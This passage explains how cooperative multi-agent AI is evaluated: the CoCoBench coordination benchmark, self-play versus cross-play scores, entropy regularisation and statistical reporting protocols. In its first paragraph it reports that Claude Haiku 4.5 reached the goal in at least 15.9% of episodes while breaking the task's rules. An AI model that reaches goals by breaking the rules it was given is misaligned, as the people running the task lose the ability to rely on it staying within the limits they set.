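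Benchmarks can also score how well agents coordinate. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives teams of language-model agents 897 simulated household tasks of four types: dividing up work, doing steps in the right order, sharing a tool and handing over objects. Each episode receives a success result and a separate coordination score between 0 and 1. For a shared tool, the score is the share of attempts to use it that avoid a clash, reduced if the team takes longer than a reference plan. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the goal in 63.1% of episodes but followed the task's rules in only 47.2%, so in at least 15.9% of episodes it reached the goal while breaking them. The coordination score covers only what a team attempts, so Cosmos3-Nano-16B scored 0.86 on the shared-tool tasks despite completing only 1.7% of them.

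### Pairing agents from separate training runs

A convention can give a team a perfect score and still be useless with any other partner. Cross-play tests for this by combining agents from separately trained teams. For two-agent teams *a* and *b*, the cross-play score is

$$XP(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,J(\pi_a^1,\pi_b^2) + J(\pi_b^1,\pi_a^2)\,\right]$$

where the upper number shows which role an agent plays. The self-play score is the ordinary return of a team that trained together. If average self-play is much higher than average cross-play, the teams have settled on incompatible conventions.

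*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions.

| | Agent 2: first | Agent 2: second | Agent 2: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: first | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1: second | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1: third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team earns 2 if both agents always choose the first action, or if both always choose the second. The game favours neither convention. If half the teams settle on each, randomly paired agents from separately trained teams earn 2 half the time and −2 otherwise, for an average of 0. Agents that always choose the third action earn only 1, but they earn it with any partner.

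A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores shows that the return depends on partners matching each other's choices. For example, two Hallway teams that enter the goal at different fixed steps would each win every game, but a mixed pair would always lose. Equal scores don't show whether a task needs cooperation, because they occur both when agents never affect one another and when agents must cooperate but have only one sensible way to do it.

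The size of the gap also depends on the training settings. PPO usually includes an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. Forkel and colleagues proved that with a large enough bonus, an idealised form of policy-gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and that this policy doesn't depend on arbitrary labels. In the three-action game, the minimum bonus weight needed for this is somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

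In this game, a convention disappears when a partner acts almost at random, because the first and second actions then each earn 1/3 on average, while the third earns 1. The same effect causes relative overgeneralisation. In the climbing game it leads agents to a reward of 5 instead of 11, whereas here it leads them to an action that works with any partner. Forkel and colleagues likewise found that a bonus large enough to bring all runs to the same policy can make that policy extremely poor, as it did in the card game Yokai.

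Earlier studies had reported that independent PPO did badly in cross-play in Hanabi. But with a recurrent network and an entropy weight of 0.05, it outperformed all the methods designed specifically for cross-play. In Overcooked, raising the entropy weight to 0.5, at least five times what earlier papers had used, could still improve cross-play. Some published cross-play failures may therefore have occurred because nobody had tried a wide enough range of entropy weights. Forkel and colleagues recommend measuring both self-play and cross-play while tuning the entropy weight.

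Most cross-play studies vary only the random seed of a single program. Two groups that implemented the same method independently would also differ in many small choices, so varying only the seed might make agents look more compatible than they are. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026) with Other-Play, a method that trains agents not to rely on arbitrary labels. They wrote 22 variants of the program for Yokai, with different networks, learning-rate schedules and other details, and trained each with eight seeds. They discarded the half that scored too low in self-play. Among the rest, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 when paired, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85.

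The usual test therefore held up, but the evidence comes from one game, one learning algorithm and variants by a single group. The usual way of averaging also has a statistical weakness, because eight seeds form 28 pairs but each seed takes part in seven of them. In one variant, three seeds produced weak policies, so 18 of the 28 pairs included at least one. A confidence interval that treats the 28 pairs as independent would be much too narrow. Wolski and colleagues used each seed in only one pairing per variant to estimate the uncertainty. They also warn that cross-play scores tend to form separate clusters, some of which can be missed with only a few seeds.

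### Runs, averages and the choice of tasks

Too few training runs can make either a benchmark or a method look better than it is. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reviewed 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Reported results for QMIX on the same StarCraft map differed even when the game version, training time and all other stated details matched.

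One recommended protocol uses ten training runs per method, 32 test episodes at each checkpoint, and 320 test episodes for the best policy found. Ten runs still leave a lot of uncertainty when each run either solves the task or fails. If six of ten runs succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of success is 26% to 88%, compared with 15% to 95% if three of five succeed.

To average results over several tasks, Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the results and averages the rest, so a few extreme runs have little effect. They estimate its uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs at random from each task's results, with replacement, and recalculates the mean each time. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of these means.

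The interquartile mean suits scores that vary smoothly, but it can mislead on a single sparse-reward task. If two of eight runs score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25, but the interquartile mean is 0 because it discards both successes. If six runs score 1, the interquartile mean is 1 because it discards both failures. The share of successful runs is a clearer summary for tasks like forced-cooperation foraging.

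Before averaging, the protocol rescales each task's returns so that the lowest among the compared methods becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This magnifies tiny differences on tasks where every method nearly fails. In the hardest three-player foraging task of the 2025 comparison, QMIX would score close to 1 with a return of 0.08. Setting 0 at the return of a do-nothing policy and 1 at the planner's optimum avoids this problem.

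The choice of tasks can change a ranking even if every run is sound. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original StarCraft data, with five runs per method on 14 maps, and confirmed that QMIX outperformed VDN. They then kept only six maps, two each from the easy, medium and hard groups, a common selection in published papers. On those maps the two methods performed equally well, and VDN learned faster. They therefore want a benchmark's designers, instead of the researchers who use it, to set the minimum set of tasks that every study must report.
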